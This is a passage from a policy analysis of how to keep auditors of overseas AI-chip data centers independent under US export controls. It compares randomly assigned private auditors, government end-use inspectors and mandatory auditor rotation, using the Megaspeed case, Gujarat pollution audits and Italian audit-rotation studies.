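Before each draw, every firm would list its work over the previous two years for the operator and the operator's owners, main customers and chip suppliers. It would also name anyone who regularly refers clients to it, since the Delve case suggests that an intermediary can matter more than any single client. Software would exclude firms with a conflict and draw from the rest, giving more sites to firms with more staff. The chosen firm could not sell the operator anything else for two years after the audit.

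Italy draws three names for each auditor post, and the second person drawn takes the post if the first refuses or is ineligible. About 20% of first-drawn candidates refuse, most often because they live far away. Refusals could be more common when the data center is on another continent, so the fund would have to pay for travel. Operators could object to a firm only on grounds listed in advance, such as a conflict of interest. Otherwise they could reject one firm after another until the draw produced a lenient one.

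The operator would pay a levy before its auditor is drawn at random, and could not get it back after a bad report. A circular from the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) describes a simple version in which companies pay the board a fixed yearly fee based on their size, and the board picks the auditors at random and pays them. For data centers, the number of chips would be a reasonable measure of size. Charging by the number of customers would match the auditor's work more closely, but it would give operators a reason to hide customers.

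BIS probably could not impose the levy on its own authority. The Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for processing license applications, so Congress would have to authorize the levy or pay for the audits from the federal budget.

The auditor would send the report to BIS and the operator at the same time. The operator would then have a fixed period to correct factual errors, and BIS would see both the original and the corrections. The host government would also receive a copy, with customers' business secrets removed if necessary.

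### What the fund would cost

Suppose the system covers 40 sites, each audit costs $400,000 and BIS orders a full backcheck of one audit in ten:

40 × $400,000 = $16.0 million

4 × $400,000 = $1.6 million

Total = $17.6 million a year

This comes to $440,000 per site. For the Malaysian operator with 5,000 chips, the cost would rise from $80 to $88 a chip. Operators would pay the $16 million even if they hired their own auditors, so the backchecks are the main new expense. The total excludes the cost of running the roster and the draw.

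Four backchecks a year would deter some auditors, but BIS would learn little from them about the quality of the audits. If one audit in ten missed a violation, and backchecks always found what the first auditor had missed, the chance that all four found nothing new would still be 66% (0.9⁴). With ten firms on the roster, each would be backchecked on average only once every two and a half years, too rarely for BIS to base their pay on accuracy as the researchers did in Gujarat. Repeating one audit in five, as in Gujarat, would raise the total to $19.2 million.

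### How the auditor's incentives change

Random assignment lowers the chance that an auditor who reports a violation will lose the operator's future fees (q in the earlier inequality, q × V > p × L), because the operator no longer chooses the auditor. That chance might not fall to zero, since the auditor could still hope for a consulting contract with the operator after the two-year ban.

Backchecks raise p, the chance that a missed violation is discovered. If a backcheck exposes 80% of missed violations and BIS repeats one audit in ten, p rises from 5% to 12.6%. The table keeps V at $2 million and assumes that assignment cuts q from 50% to 5%. These figures are illustrative, like those in the original calculation.

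| Arrangement | q | p | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator chooses and pays | 50% | 5% | $20 million |
| Operator chooses and pays; BIS adds backchecks | 50% | 12.6% | $7.9 million |
| BIS assigns and the fund pays | 5% | 5% | $2 million |
| BIS assigns and the fund pays; BIS adds backchecks | 5% | 12.6% | $0.8 million |

The roster also gives the auditor more to lose. A firm with four of the 40 sites would earn $1.6 million a year from the fund, so removal for five years would cost it $8 million in fees. That is ten times the amount in the last row, but the firm risks losing it only if BIS is willing to remove firms.

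Bribery could undo much of this. If the operator secretly offered the auditor $1 million, L would have to exceed $8.7 million even with assignment and backchecks. The operator might well find the bribe worthwhile if its access to chips were worth $10 million a year. But both sides would have to knowingly commit a crime, whereas an auditor who hopes to keep a client can be lenient without ever discussing it with the operator.

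Assignment may also reduce the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues describe, because an auditor whom BIS assigns and pays has more reason to think of BIS as the client.

The 80% success rate for backchecks is the weakest figure in the table, because it is plausible for missing chips but optimistic for hidden owners. If backchecks found only 20% of hidden owners, p would be 6.9% and L would have to exceed $1.4 million. The second auditor would find more hidden owners by starting from bank payments and login records instead of the first auditor's file.

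BIS could also test auditors with a planted case. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. If the host government agreed, BIS could arrange for a test company with a concealed Chinese parent to rent a few chips, then check whether the auditor found the parent.

### Too few qualified auditors

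At the illustrative rate of $250 an hour used earlier, 44 audits would take 70,400 hours, or only about 44 people working 1,600 hours a year each. Finding people who understand both chip clusters and shell companies may be difficult, but a reliable fee could attract them. In an earlier version of the Gujarat paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) reported that many of the best-regarded auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses to focus on consulting. When the experiment offered a higher fee, more auditors applied than it could use. In Italy, almost 14,000 new auditors joined the lists after the reform.

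A shortage of firms would be a bigger problem than a shortage of staff. If only three firms qualified, BIS would hesitate to remove one and lose a third of its audit capacity, and the firms would know it. BIS could approve small specialist firms and let them form teams, though small firms may find it harder to send people abroad.

### Trade secrets and knowledge of the site

An operator that hires its own auditor can avoid a firm that also works for a competitor. Under random assignment, it would need another way to protect its confidential information. BIS could treat work for a direct competitor as a conflict of interest, although each exclusion would shrink the pool of eligible auditors. The auditor could also read customer contracts on the operator's premises without taking copies, and report only the findings and the documents that support them. But the auditor must be able to see those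 contracts, or the operator could hide a forbidden customer by claiming confidentiality.

A newly assigned auditor also has to learn the layout of the site, its network and its customers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than one year where this takes a lot of work. In a newer summary of the Italian study, Vannutelli reports that the reform had larger effects where auditors had more expertise, which suggests a trade-off between avoiding bias and keeping knowledge. BIS could assign each auditor to a site for three years, as Italy does. The auditor would have time to learn the site, and the operator could not dismiss the auditor early or offer a renewal.

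### Consent from the host country

A private auditor on a BIS roster would have no legal right to enter a building in Malaysia. BIS could make access a condition of the chip license, so an operator that refused entry would lose its supply of chips. That may persuade the operator, but the host government could still forbid operators to hand over customer records or keep the auditors out, as China's government did for years with US audit inspectors.

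The host government would have more reason to agree if it helped run the system. It could propose local firms for the roster, send an observer to the draw and receive the reports. BIS would still need to approve every firm, because a government that wants more data centers may prefer lenient auditors. The two governments would have to agree on these terms before the chips ship, while BIS can still withhold them.

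## Inspectors employed by the government

A common fund would still send private firms into data centers. BIS could send its own officials instead, as it already does to some of the foreign companies that receive controlled goods. They would be more reliable than private auditors if four things were true:

1. An inspector's pay does not depend on the operator.
2. The government has enough people with the right skills.
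3. Those people can get into data centers abroad.
4. Their superiors want to hear about violations.

### Pay: nuclear plants and the Boeing 737 MAX

A government can charge companies for inspections without giving the companies any influence over the inspectors. US nuclear plants and other licensees fund nearly all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) budget through fees, including an hourly charge for inspections. But Congress sets that budget and the fees go to the Treasury, so an inspector's salary doesn't depend on whether a plant's owner is happy with the inspector. The NRC also chooses the resident inspectors, who have offices at the plants. The owner cannot dismiss them and must give them the same immediate access to the plant as its own employees.

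When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX, Boeing chose and paid the employees who did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and they reported to Boeing managers. Under an older system, the FAA had appointed such engineers itself and they had reported to FAA staff. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the crashes cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure.

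Deception was also a cause, alongside the pressure on these employees. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A deceived official can approve a dangerous design regardless of who pays their salary. Congress still tightened the delegation rules, requiring the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer selects for this work.

BIS could follow the NRC's example and bill the Malaysian operator $400,000 for an inspection without giving it any say in who conducts it. Congress would first have to authorize the fee.

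### How many checks BIS can make

BIS calls its inspections abroad end-use checks. In a pre-license check, an officer visits a prospective buyer before the goods ship to find out whether the company is real and likely to use them as it promises. A post-shipment verification checks whether the goods arrived and what the buyer is doing with them.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the agency completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, up from just over 1,400 in 60 countries the year before. Only 54 took place before licensing, when BIS can still block the export of chips by denying a license, and the other 1,786 took place after shipment.

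Export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. As of 2025 there were only 11 of these officers, according to congress.wiki, which summarizes a bill that would place at least 20 abroad. The average workload follows from these figures:

0.88 × 1,840 ÷ 11 ≈ 147 checks per officer a year

1,600 hours ÷ 147 ≈ 11 hours per check

Those 11 hours have to cover preparation, travel and writing up the result. At the illustrative rate of $250 an hour, the Malaysian operator's yearly audit takes 1,600 hours, so one such audit would take an officer about a year. An end-use check is therefore a much smaller job than an export-compliance audit, and the number of checks is a poor guide to how many data centers BIS could examine thoroughly.

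The Commerce Department's inspector general, OIG (2026), reports that officers verify less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. This figure covers all controlled items, and BIS could choose to concentrate on AI chips.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Congress kept the budget at about $191 million in 2025 and raised it to about $235 million for 2026. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026 but gives no number.

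Full audits of 40 data centers would take 64,000 hours a year, the work of 40 inspectors. Hiring them would add about 7% to BIS's 2024 workforce, which Congress could afford. It would be harder to find 40 people who understand both chip clusters and shell companies, since technology companies and law firms want the same people and can pay them more.

### Consent and the limits of a short visit

Under international law, a government's officials may not carry out inspections in another country without that country's consent. A private auditor can usually enter with the operator's permission alone, unless local law forbids it. A BIS officer also needs the host government's consent, even if the operator accepted inspections as a condition of its chip license.

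China long used this requirement to delay checks. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a host government prevented a check for 60 days, it would start putting the company on its Unverified List, which restricts what exporters can send it. After another 60 days, the company could go on the Entity List. That December BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List because it had completed their checks. The threat works because the company wants US goods and can lobby its government to let the officers in, so it works less well on a company that already has all the chips it needs.

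Consent also usually gives the host government advance notice. If an official there warns the operator, the visit is no longer a surprise.

Once inside, an officer can learn a lot about the hardware in one day. The Malaysian operator's 5,000 chips would fill 625 servers of eight chips each. If the operator had secretly sold 31 of those servers, about 5%, an officer who asked to see 50 chosen at random from the inventory would have a 93% chance of picking at least one that was gone. But the result only holds for that day. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes smuggling cases in which companies took the chips out of servers after an inspection.

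Checking remote customers takes much longer, because the officer would need contracts, payment records and months of login data, and then time to trace the owners. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported in 2025 that Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which was not necessarily illegal. An officer could have confirmed that every chip was in its rack without learning who was renting them.

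A short visit therefore works best for the part of the audit that payment distorts least. The operator's influence over a private auditor matters most when the auditor checks customer ownership, and 11 hours is too little time to investigate that.

### Megaspeed: checks by the seller and by the state

Both Nvidia and the US government examined Megaspeed, so the case allows a rough comparison of a seller's checks with a government's. Much of the evidence comes from press reports that cite unnamed officials, and there were no public charges as of December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

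Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to customs records that MEXC cites from Bloomberg. A letter published by Senator Cotton's office in October 2025 puts Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-center sales for the previous year. Nvidia therefore had a financial reason to find that nothing was wrong. Its board is also investigating a personal relationship between Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, and a Megaspeed executive. Such a relationship would be a conflict of interest even if it never influenced a check.

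Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed as a customer, and its top lawyer later said the review had raised no "red flags". But The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) points out that Megaspeed had no revenue and unclear ownership. A new cloud company may well have no revenue, but a reviewer should ask where a company with no income gets the money to order billions of dollars of chips.

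Nvidia also sent staff to Megaspeed's data centers. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports that, a year later, Huang told senators that Nvidia's teams had found no evidence of diversion but that some of the equipment was still in boxes. Nvidia's lawyer stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes.

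Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. If the boxes were the reason, Megaspeed's reluctance came months before Nvidia said everything was in place. Nvidia may have seen the boxes in the meantime. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses but did not say how many chips it had found there.

Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg found two other problems. Two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia had also given US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed bought through server makers and other partners, and that count was 50,000 too low. The shortfall could be an honest error, since Nvidia depends on its partners' records for those sales, but officials could not have relied on the count either way.

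In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) wrote that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement conducted an on-site end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Singapore had a reason to help, because it had been investigating the company for possible false declarations since February, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). The joint statement does not give the result of the check. The letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a press report that US officials found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center.

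| Check | What the checker said | What others reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's customer review | No "red flags" | No revenue and unclear ownership (The Straits Times) |
| Nvidia's site visits | No evidence of diversion | Two of eight operators had no Megaspeed hardware (Bloomberg) |
| Nvidia's count of chips sold through partners | A total for US officials | 50,000 chips too low (Bloomberg) |
| BIS and Singaporean check, June 2025 | No published result | US officials found chips still in boxes at a Malaysian site (press report) |

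Nvidia and the government apparently both saw unopened boxes. Nvidia said publicly that the hardware was in order, while the government opened a criminal investigation. This suggests that officials were more willing than the seller to treat the same evidence as a problem. But the investigation did not cut off Megaspeed's supply. The $787 million of chips that Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records arrived in November 2025, five months after the on-site check.

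### Do superiors want bad news?

Economists use the term "regulatory capture" when officials come to serve the industry they oversee. An official can be captured without taking a bribe, and sometimes without any contact with the company.

Inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) do not depend on the plants for their pay. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio by the end of December so that its owner could look for cracks in the reactor's lid. The NRC instead let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the lid, leaving only about a centimeter of steel lining to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely because it wanted to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.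 The NRC's chairman disputed this.

BIS also has conflicts of interest. Staff of the International Trade Administration, a sister agency that promotes US exports, carry out some of its end-use checks. In a report on firearms, GAO found that neither agency had guidance on separating these potentially conflicting duties, so BIS had no reasonable assurance that the checks were impartial. BIS also says that it played an important role in negotiating the chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. An inspector who found a serious violation at a data center built under one of those deals would have to tell BIS that an agreement it helped negotiate had failed. If BIS were an accounting firm, IESBA would call this a self-review threat.

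The Megaspeed investigation led to allegations of political pressure. According to a New York Times report summarized in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS agents in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior official in charge of export controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to handle the case strictly according to the rules.

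Some officials thought the contact could taint the investigation, and the case moved to the Justice Department, according to the Times. The newspaper's sources said the transfer was meant to protect the case, as quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Commerce says it acted properly, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused it of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

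Nobody has shown that Kessler or anyone else told the agents to go easy on Megaspeed. But the agents had reason to be alarmed, because a company with a large stake in the outcome had invoked their boss's name. An inspector who fears for a promotion may go easy on a company without being told to. Private auditors worry about losing a client, but they do not usually work for an agency that the client can lobby.

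Officials may also hope to work for the industry later. The effect of this "revolving door" seems to depend on what impresses future employers. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in court, perhaps to show their skill. A BIS inspector could likewise build a reputation by catching violations, or please one operator by overlooking them. Inspectors can also leak information in the hope of a job, as the PCAOB employee who gave inspection lists to KPMG did.

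The inequality used for private auditors makes the problem clearer. Suppose a job with the operator would pay an inspector $100,000 a year more than BIS does for five years, and reporting a violation cuts the chance of getting it by 20 percentage points. Reporting then costs the inspector $100,000 on average:

0.2 × (5 × $100,000) = $100,000

If the chance of exposure is 5%, a self-interested inspector reports the violation only if exposure would cost him more than $2 million. That threshold is a tenth of the private auditor's in the base case, but a civil servant who seems to have made an honest mistake may lose almost nothing. BIS could remove most of this temptation by barring inspectors from working for any operator they have inspected until several years after they leave government.

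Some evidence suggests that public inspectors often resist these pressures. *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (2025), a field study in Wisconsin, found little sign that state staff undercounted violations to stay on good terms with the farms they regulate. The staff confirmed manure on fields about as often as a second organization did, and satellite images supported many of the reports.

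The State Department inspects foreign buyers of US weapons, and just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavorable, according to *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. The inspectors clearly do report problems, but this rate does not show how many violations they missed, because a high rate can also come from visiting the riskiest buyers.

### More inspections in Gujarat

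BIS could make more checks if Congress paid for them, but more visits alone might change little. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Unlike their audit study, it examined inspections by state employees.

The regulator roughly doubled inspections at half of a sample of nearly 1,000 plants. It had to assign the extra visits at random, although officials normally chose which plants to visit. The other half of the sample continued under the ordinary system.

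Plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more often. One likely reason is that the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves, and only extreme polluters faced serious penalties.

The researchers then built a mathematical model of how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. They estimated that half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants that officials expected to pollute the most could receive ten. They also estimated that the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

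Discretion can hide favoritism, since an official who chooses which factories to inspect can avoid a friend's. In Gujarat discretion seems to have mostly helped, because officials knew which plants were likely to be polluting heavily. BIS may know less about its targets. Factories had records of earlier pollution readings and gave off visible smoke, but a data center with a forbidden customer looks like any other. The threefold difference also comes from a model, so it is less certain than the finding that extra random inspections achieved little.

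### Officials who re-inspect private audits

BIS could combine the two approaches by leaving the yearly audits to private firms and having its own officials repeat some of them, much as the PCAOB inspects financial audits. Repeating one audit in ten across 40 sites would take 6,400 hours, or four full-time inspectors instead of 40. These inspectors could spend months on each site and trace its customers, which an officer with 147 checks a year cannot do. They would also act as the backcheckers who were essential to the first Gujarat experiment.

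BIS would have to decide which audits to repeat. Suppose private auditors have missed violations at four of the 40 sites, and officials' own choices are three times as likely as a random draw to land on one of them. If every repeat audit finds what the first auditor missed, the expected results are:

| How BIS chooses four sites | Missed violations found per year |
|---|---|
| All at random | 0.4 |
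| All by officials | 1.2 |
| Two at random, two by officials | 0.8 |

It is probably best for officials to choose half the sites and to pick the rest at random, although officials find the most violations when they choose every site. Officials can use customs data, tips and classified intelligence that no private auditor would see. The random half means that no operator or auditor can rely on a friend at BIS to keep it off the list, and over several years it gives a fair estimate of how often auditors miss violations. BIS would have to keep the list secret from both the auditors and the operators.

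Private audits could also put pressure on officials. An inspector's superior can quietly ignore an internal memo, but it is harder to ignore a written finding that an outside firm has sent to BIS and the host government at the same time. This does not solve the problem FedRAMP faced with GCC High, where reviewers put their doubts in writing and the government still approved the product because agencies were already using it.

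BIS could at least make such decisions visible by publishing how many repeat audits contradicted the first and how long it took to act on each finding. It could do so without naming the operators, whose license information the law protects. Because BIS has not published the result of its June 2025 check at Megaspeed, outsiders cannot tell whether its agents missed the problem or found it and waited for their superiors to act.

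## Replacing the auditor after a fixed term

A government that lets operators hire and pay their own auditors can still limit how long each auditor stays. Under partner rotation, the audit firm stays but puts a different partner in charge. Under firm rotation, the operator has to hire another firm. Under compulsory re-tendering, the operator has to invite bids after a set number of years, but the current auditor may bid and win.

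Supporters of a time limit hope it will leave the auditor with less future income to lose by reporting a violation, and break up relationships that have become too comfortable. Firm rotation can do both. Partner rotation brings in a new person but leaves the firm's income from the client intact. Re-tendering may do neither, and it gives the auditor a particular reason to please the client in the year before bids are due.

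### A three-year term without renewal

In the base case of the inequality, the Malaysian operator's auditor expects five more years of fees, or $2 million, and gains by staying silent unless exposure would cost it more than $20 million. Suppose BIS instead limits every audit firm to three years at a site and forbids renewal. An auditor in its first year then has only two years of later fees to lose:

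q × V = 0.5 × (2 × $400,000) = $400,000

L must exceed $400,000 ÷ 0.05 = $8 million

In the second year the figure falls to $4 million. In the third year it is zero because the operator has no future fees to withhold, though it could still delay paying the current bill.

The auditor is under the most pressure in its first year because early dismissal would then cause it to lose the most future fees. If BIS also banned dismissal without good cause, those fees would no longer be at risk in any year. Italy's audit rules for listed companies partly did this by requiring a company to keep its auditor for at least three years.

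A successor may also discover what the previous auditor missed. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2013), quotes a remark from a US regulator's paper that Arthur Andersen would have had a very different relationship with Enron in 1996 if it had known that a rival was taking over in 1997. If the Malaysian auditor's successor had a 20% chance of exposing a hidden owner, p would rise from 5% to 24%, and the $8 million would fall to about $1.7 million. This assumes that the successor reports what it finds and that the records show the violation is old.

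### Hope of work elsewhere

The operator may have other ways to reward a lenient auditor. Suppose its parent company also owns a data center in Indonesia that will soon need an auditor for three years at the same fee, a contract worth $1.2 million. In the table, reporting a violation in Malaysia is assumed to cut the auditor's chance of getting that contract by 50 percentage points.

| Year of the term | Later fees from the Malaysian site | L must exceed | L must exceed with the Indonesian contract in prospect |
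|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800,000 | $8 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $400,000 | $4 million | $16 million |
| 3 | None | $0 | $12 million |

The limit achieves nothing in the first year, because the auditor again has $2 million at stake. Consulting work would have the same effect. According to Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, outside monitors tend to be more lenient when they can sell the client other services.

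*Duration of the audit engagement* (2019), from the European Union's audit overseers (CEAOB), explains that the time limit in European financial audit rules applies to each company separately, so when a parent has to change its auditor, its subsidiaries do not have to. BIS could close this gap by counting an audit firm's years with the whole corporate group and barring the firm from all of the group's sites once it reaches the limit.

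Unrelated operators are a harder problem. A specialist firm that audits eight sites on three-year terms would have to replace two or three clients every year. If operators tell each other about their auditors, a reputation for strictness could lose the firm more business than any single client provides. As long as operators hire their own auditors, frequent rotation would leave every audit firm in roughly the same position as New York's newly opened vehicle-test stations, always needing new customers.

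### The law in the United States and Europe

US law requires audit partners to rotate off a listed company's audit but doesn't limit how long the company can keep the same audit firm. According to SEC staff guidance reproduced by PwC (2003), the lead partner and the concurring partner, who reviews the work, must leave after five years and stay away for another five. Other audit partners may serve for seven years and must then stay away for two. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) attributes the lack of a limit on firms to heavy lobbying by the accounting industry.

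The PCAOB reopened the question in August 2011 by asking for comments on mandatory firm rotation. In *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*, PCAOB chairman Doty (2011) presented rotation as a "counterweight" to the conflict that arises when the client pays the auditor. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid mandatory rotation (Journal of Accountancy). Representative Gregory Meeks, a sponsor of the bill, argued that no data showed rotation would improve audits (Hamilton, 2013).

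The U.S. House's *Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act* would also have stopped the PCAOB from requiring companies to use specific auditors, ruling out assignment by a public body. The bill never became law, but the PCAOB dropped firm rotation in early 2014 under political pressure, as Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020) recount in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*.

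Since June 2016 the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years, and the old firm may not return for four. Key partners must leave the audit after seven years and stay away for three. Member states may extend the limit for firms to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if a second firm audits alongside the first. A regulator can add two more years in exceptional cases. The original proposal set the limit at six years, according to Horton and colleagues.

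After the Wirecard scandal, Germany stopped letting listed companies keep the same auditor for more than ten years and cut the limit for key audit partners from seven years to five, according to Gibson Dunn's *Consequences of Wirecard Scandal*. EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade, so even a strict ten-year limit would have removed it only around the time of the collapse.

Audit firms could also try to restart their fixed term. The European overseers' non-binding guidelines recommend counting the years before a merger of audit firms, or before any break shorter than four years, toward the term. BIS would need similar rules, since a small security firm can easily re-register under a new name.

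### Italy's experience with firm rotation

Italy has the longest record. It passed its law in 1975 and applied it to all listed companies from the mid-1980s. Auditors served three-year terms that the company could renew twice, up to nine years in total. (The random draw for municipal auditors is a separate and later reform.)

If the hope of renewal makes auditors lenient, they should be strictest in their final three-year term, when renewal is no longer possible. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta tested this using 1,184 yearly observations of 171 companies between 1985 and 2004. They compared each company's working capital, such as unsold goods and unpaid customer bills, with the amount its sales would normally require. An unexplained excess can mean that a company is inflating its profit. In the auditor's final term, the excess was lower than in the first by 1.2% of sales, or €1.2 million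 for a company with sales of €100 million.

This is what the fee argument predicts, but auditors may also have become stricter because they knew the company better after six years. The averages somewhat support the fee argument, since they barely changed between the first and second terms. Still, most companies kept their auditor for the full nine years, so the threat of losing the client may not have been very strong. The measure is also indirect, because an unusual amount of working capital can have an innocent cause.

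Another study of Italian companies, *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* by Cameran, Marra and colleagues, was less favorable to rotation. It found that the quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after they changed audit firms than in later years. New auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year but charged 16% less, and later more than made up the discount with higher fees.

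Both studies found that audits are weakest in an auditor's early years, but they explain this differently. If auditors are lenient because they want to be renewed, a single short term should help. If they are still learning the client's business, a short term would make audits worse, because auditors would be replaced just as they became useful.

### Mistakes in an auditor's first years

Other evidence supports the learning explanation. Between 1992 and 2004, 58% of the Italian regulator's disciplinary measures against audit partners concerned auditors in their first three years with a client, though that period accounted for only 39% of the observations in the sample of 171 companies. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta also summarize US research in which fraudulent reporting was more likely when the auditor had served for three years or less. Another US study found that, among companies that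 went bankrupt, newer auditors were less likely to have warned of possible failure. A Belgian study of bankrupt private companies found no such difference.

Companies in the US and Belgian studies changed auditors by choice. A company with something to hide may be more likely to look for a new auditor, so the fraud could have led to the change, rather than the change leading to the missed warning. The Italian disciplinary figures are less open to this objection because the law forced many of the changes.

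For data centers, the findings are a serious objection to a three-year limit, since every audit would then take place in an auditor's first three years. Unfamiliarity with a site matters less for counting chips, which a newcomer can do as well as anyone, and for tracing a customer's owners, which mostly requires skills an auditor can bring from another site. It matters more for checking the network, because an auditor has to learn which connections are normal before they can recognize an unusual one.

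An operator can pay for some of a new auditor's learning by funding extra hours. If a new auditor in Malaysia needed 17% more hours, as in Italy, the first year would take 272 extra hours and cost $68,000 more at $250 an hour. Spread over three years, this is less than $5 a chip per year. But operators that choose their own auditors might pick the lowest bid. A firm that offers a discount to win the job would have only two later years to recover it, so it may skip the extra hours. BIS could prevent this by setting a minimum number of hours for the first audit.

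EU law also requires the departing auditor to give its successor access to relevant information and earlier reports. This saves time, but a successor who starts from the old file may repeat mistakes in it.

### Changing the people and keeping the firm

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), measured familiarity more directly. The researchers studied 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, all by one large auditing company. They compared audits of the same factory and allowed for factories' tendency to fix problems between visits. The company assigned auditors by language, availability and seniority, so it did not deliberately send familiar auditors to the better factories.

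Audit teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5. Teams reported 8% fewer, or about 5.9, when the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand that bought its goods. Nobody knows the true number of violations, but the second difference is about twice the first, which suggests that replacing familiar auditors is a weaker remedy than changing who pays.

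Each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member was also associated with about 0.14 more violations, so two courses made nearly as much difference as replacing a returning auditor. A firm that rotated its only ownership specialist out of the Malaysian audit and sent a novice could easily lose more than it gained. Short and colleagues recommend both rotating individual auditors and sending well-trained ones.

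Evidence from financial audits also favors changing the audit partner. From 2006, Italy limited listed companies' audit partners to six years, in addition to its nine-year limit on audit firms. Horton and colleagues studied 2006 to 2012 and found that signs of manipulated earnings fell by 26% to 36% when the partner changed. Changing the firm as well brought no further improvement.

This does not prove that rotating partners would work without also rotating firms. Horton and colleagues point out that a new partner may correct a colleague's mistakes only because a rival firm will eventually see the files. They cite a study that found no improvement from partner rotation in the US, where companies do not have to change audit firms after a fixed term.

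Replacing the lead auditor within the same firm seems to keep much of the benefit of a new reviewer, but it does little to reduce the firm's financial conflict of interest. The firm has the same future fees at stake, so the $20 million threshold stays the same. A new lead auditor has no personal mistake to defend, but reporting that the customer's parent company is Chinese would still embarrass the firm that missed it last year. A small specialist firm may also have only one or two people who can lead such an audit.

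The EU requires audit firms to rotate senior staff gradually instead of replacing the whole team at once. A data-center audit firm could replace the lead auditor one year and the person who traces customer ownership the next, so that someone on the team always knows the site.

### When only a few firms qualify

Representative Maxine Waters objected to firm rotation in 2013 partly because there were few audit firms and they specialized by industry. Auditors who understand both chip clusters and shell companies would be even scarcer. With three-year terms and a four-year ban on returning, each site needs at least three qualified firms. If a site has exactly three, only one is eligible at each change of auditor from the seventh year on.

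If there were only three audit firms and the ban on returning left one eligible successor, the operator could not shop for a lenient auditor, but a conflict of interest at that firm would leave it with no auditor. Each firm would also know years ahead whose work it would inherit and who would inherit its own. The three firms could come to avoid embarrassing one another, much as accounting firms gave each other favorable peer reviews before Enron collapsed. BIS could shorten the ban to give the operator more choice, but the old auditor might then stay lenient in the hope of being rehired.

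A small market can also be a reason for rotation. In a theoretical model by Gietzmann and Sen, as summarized by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, mandatory firm rotation is worth its cost only in markets where a few clients are very important to each auditor. That condition fits a specialist that audits eight data centers better than it fits a global accounting firm. However, the result concerns a shortage of clients, and rotation is harder to carry out when auditors are scarce.

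### Who chooses the next auditor

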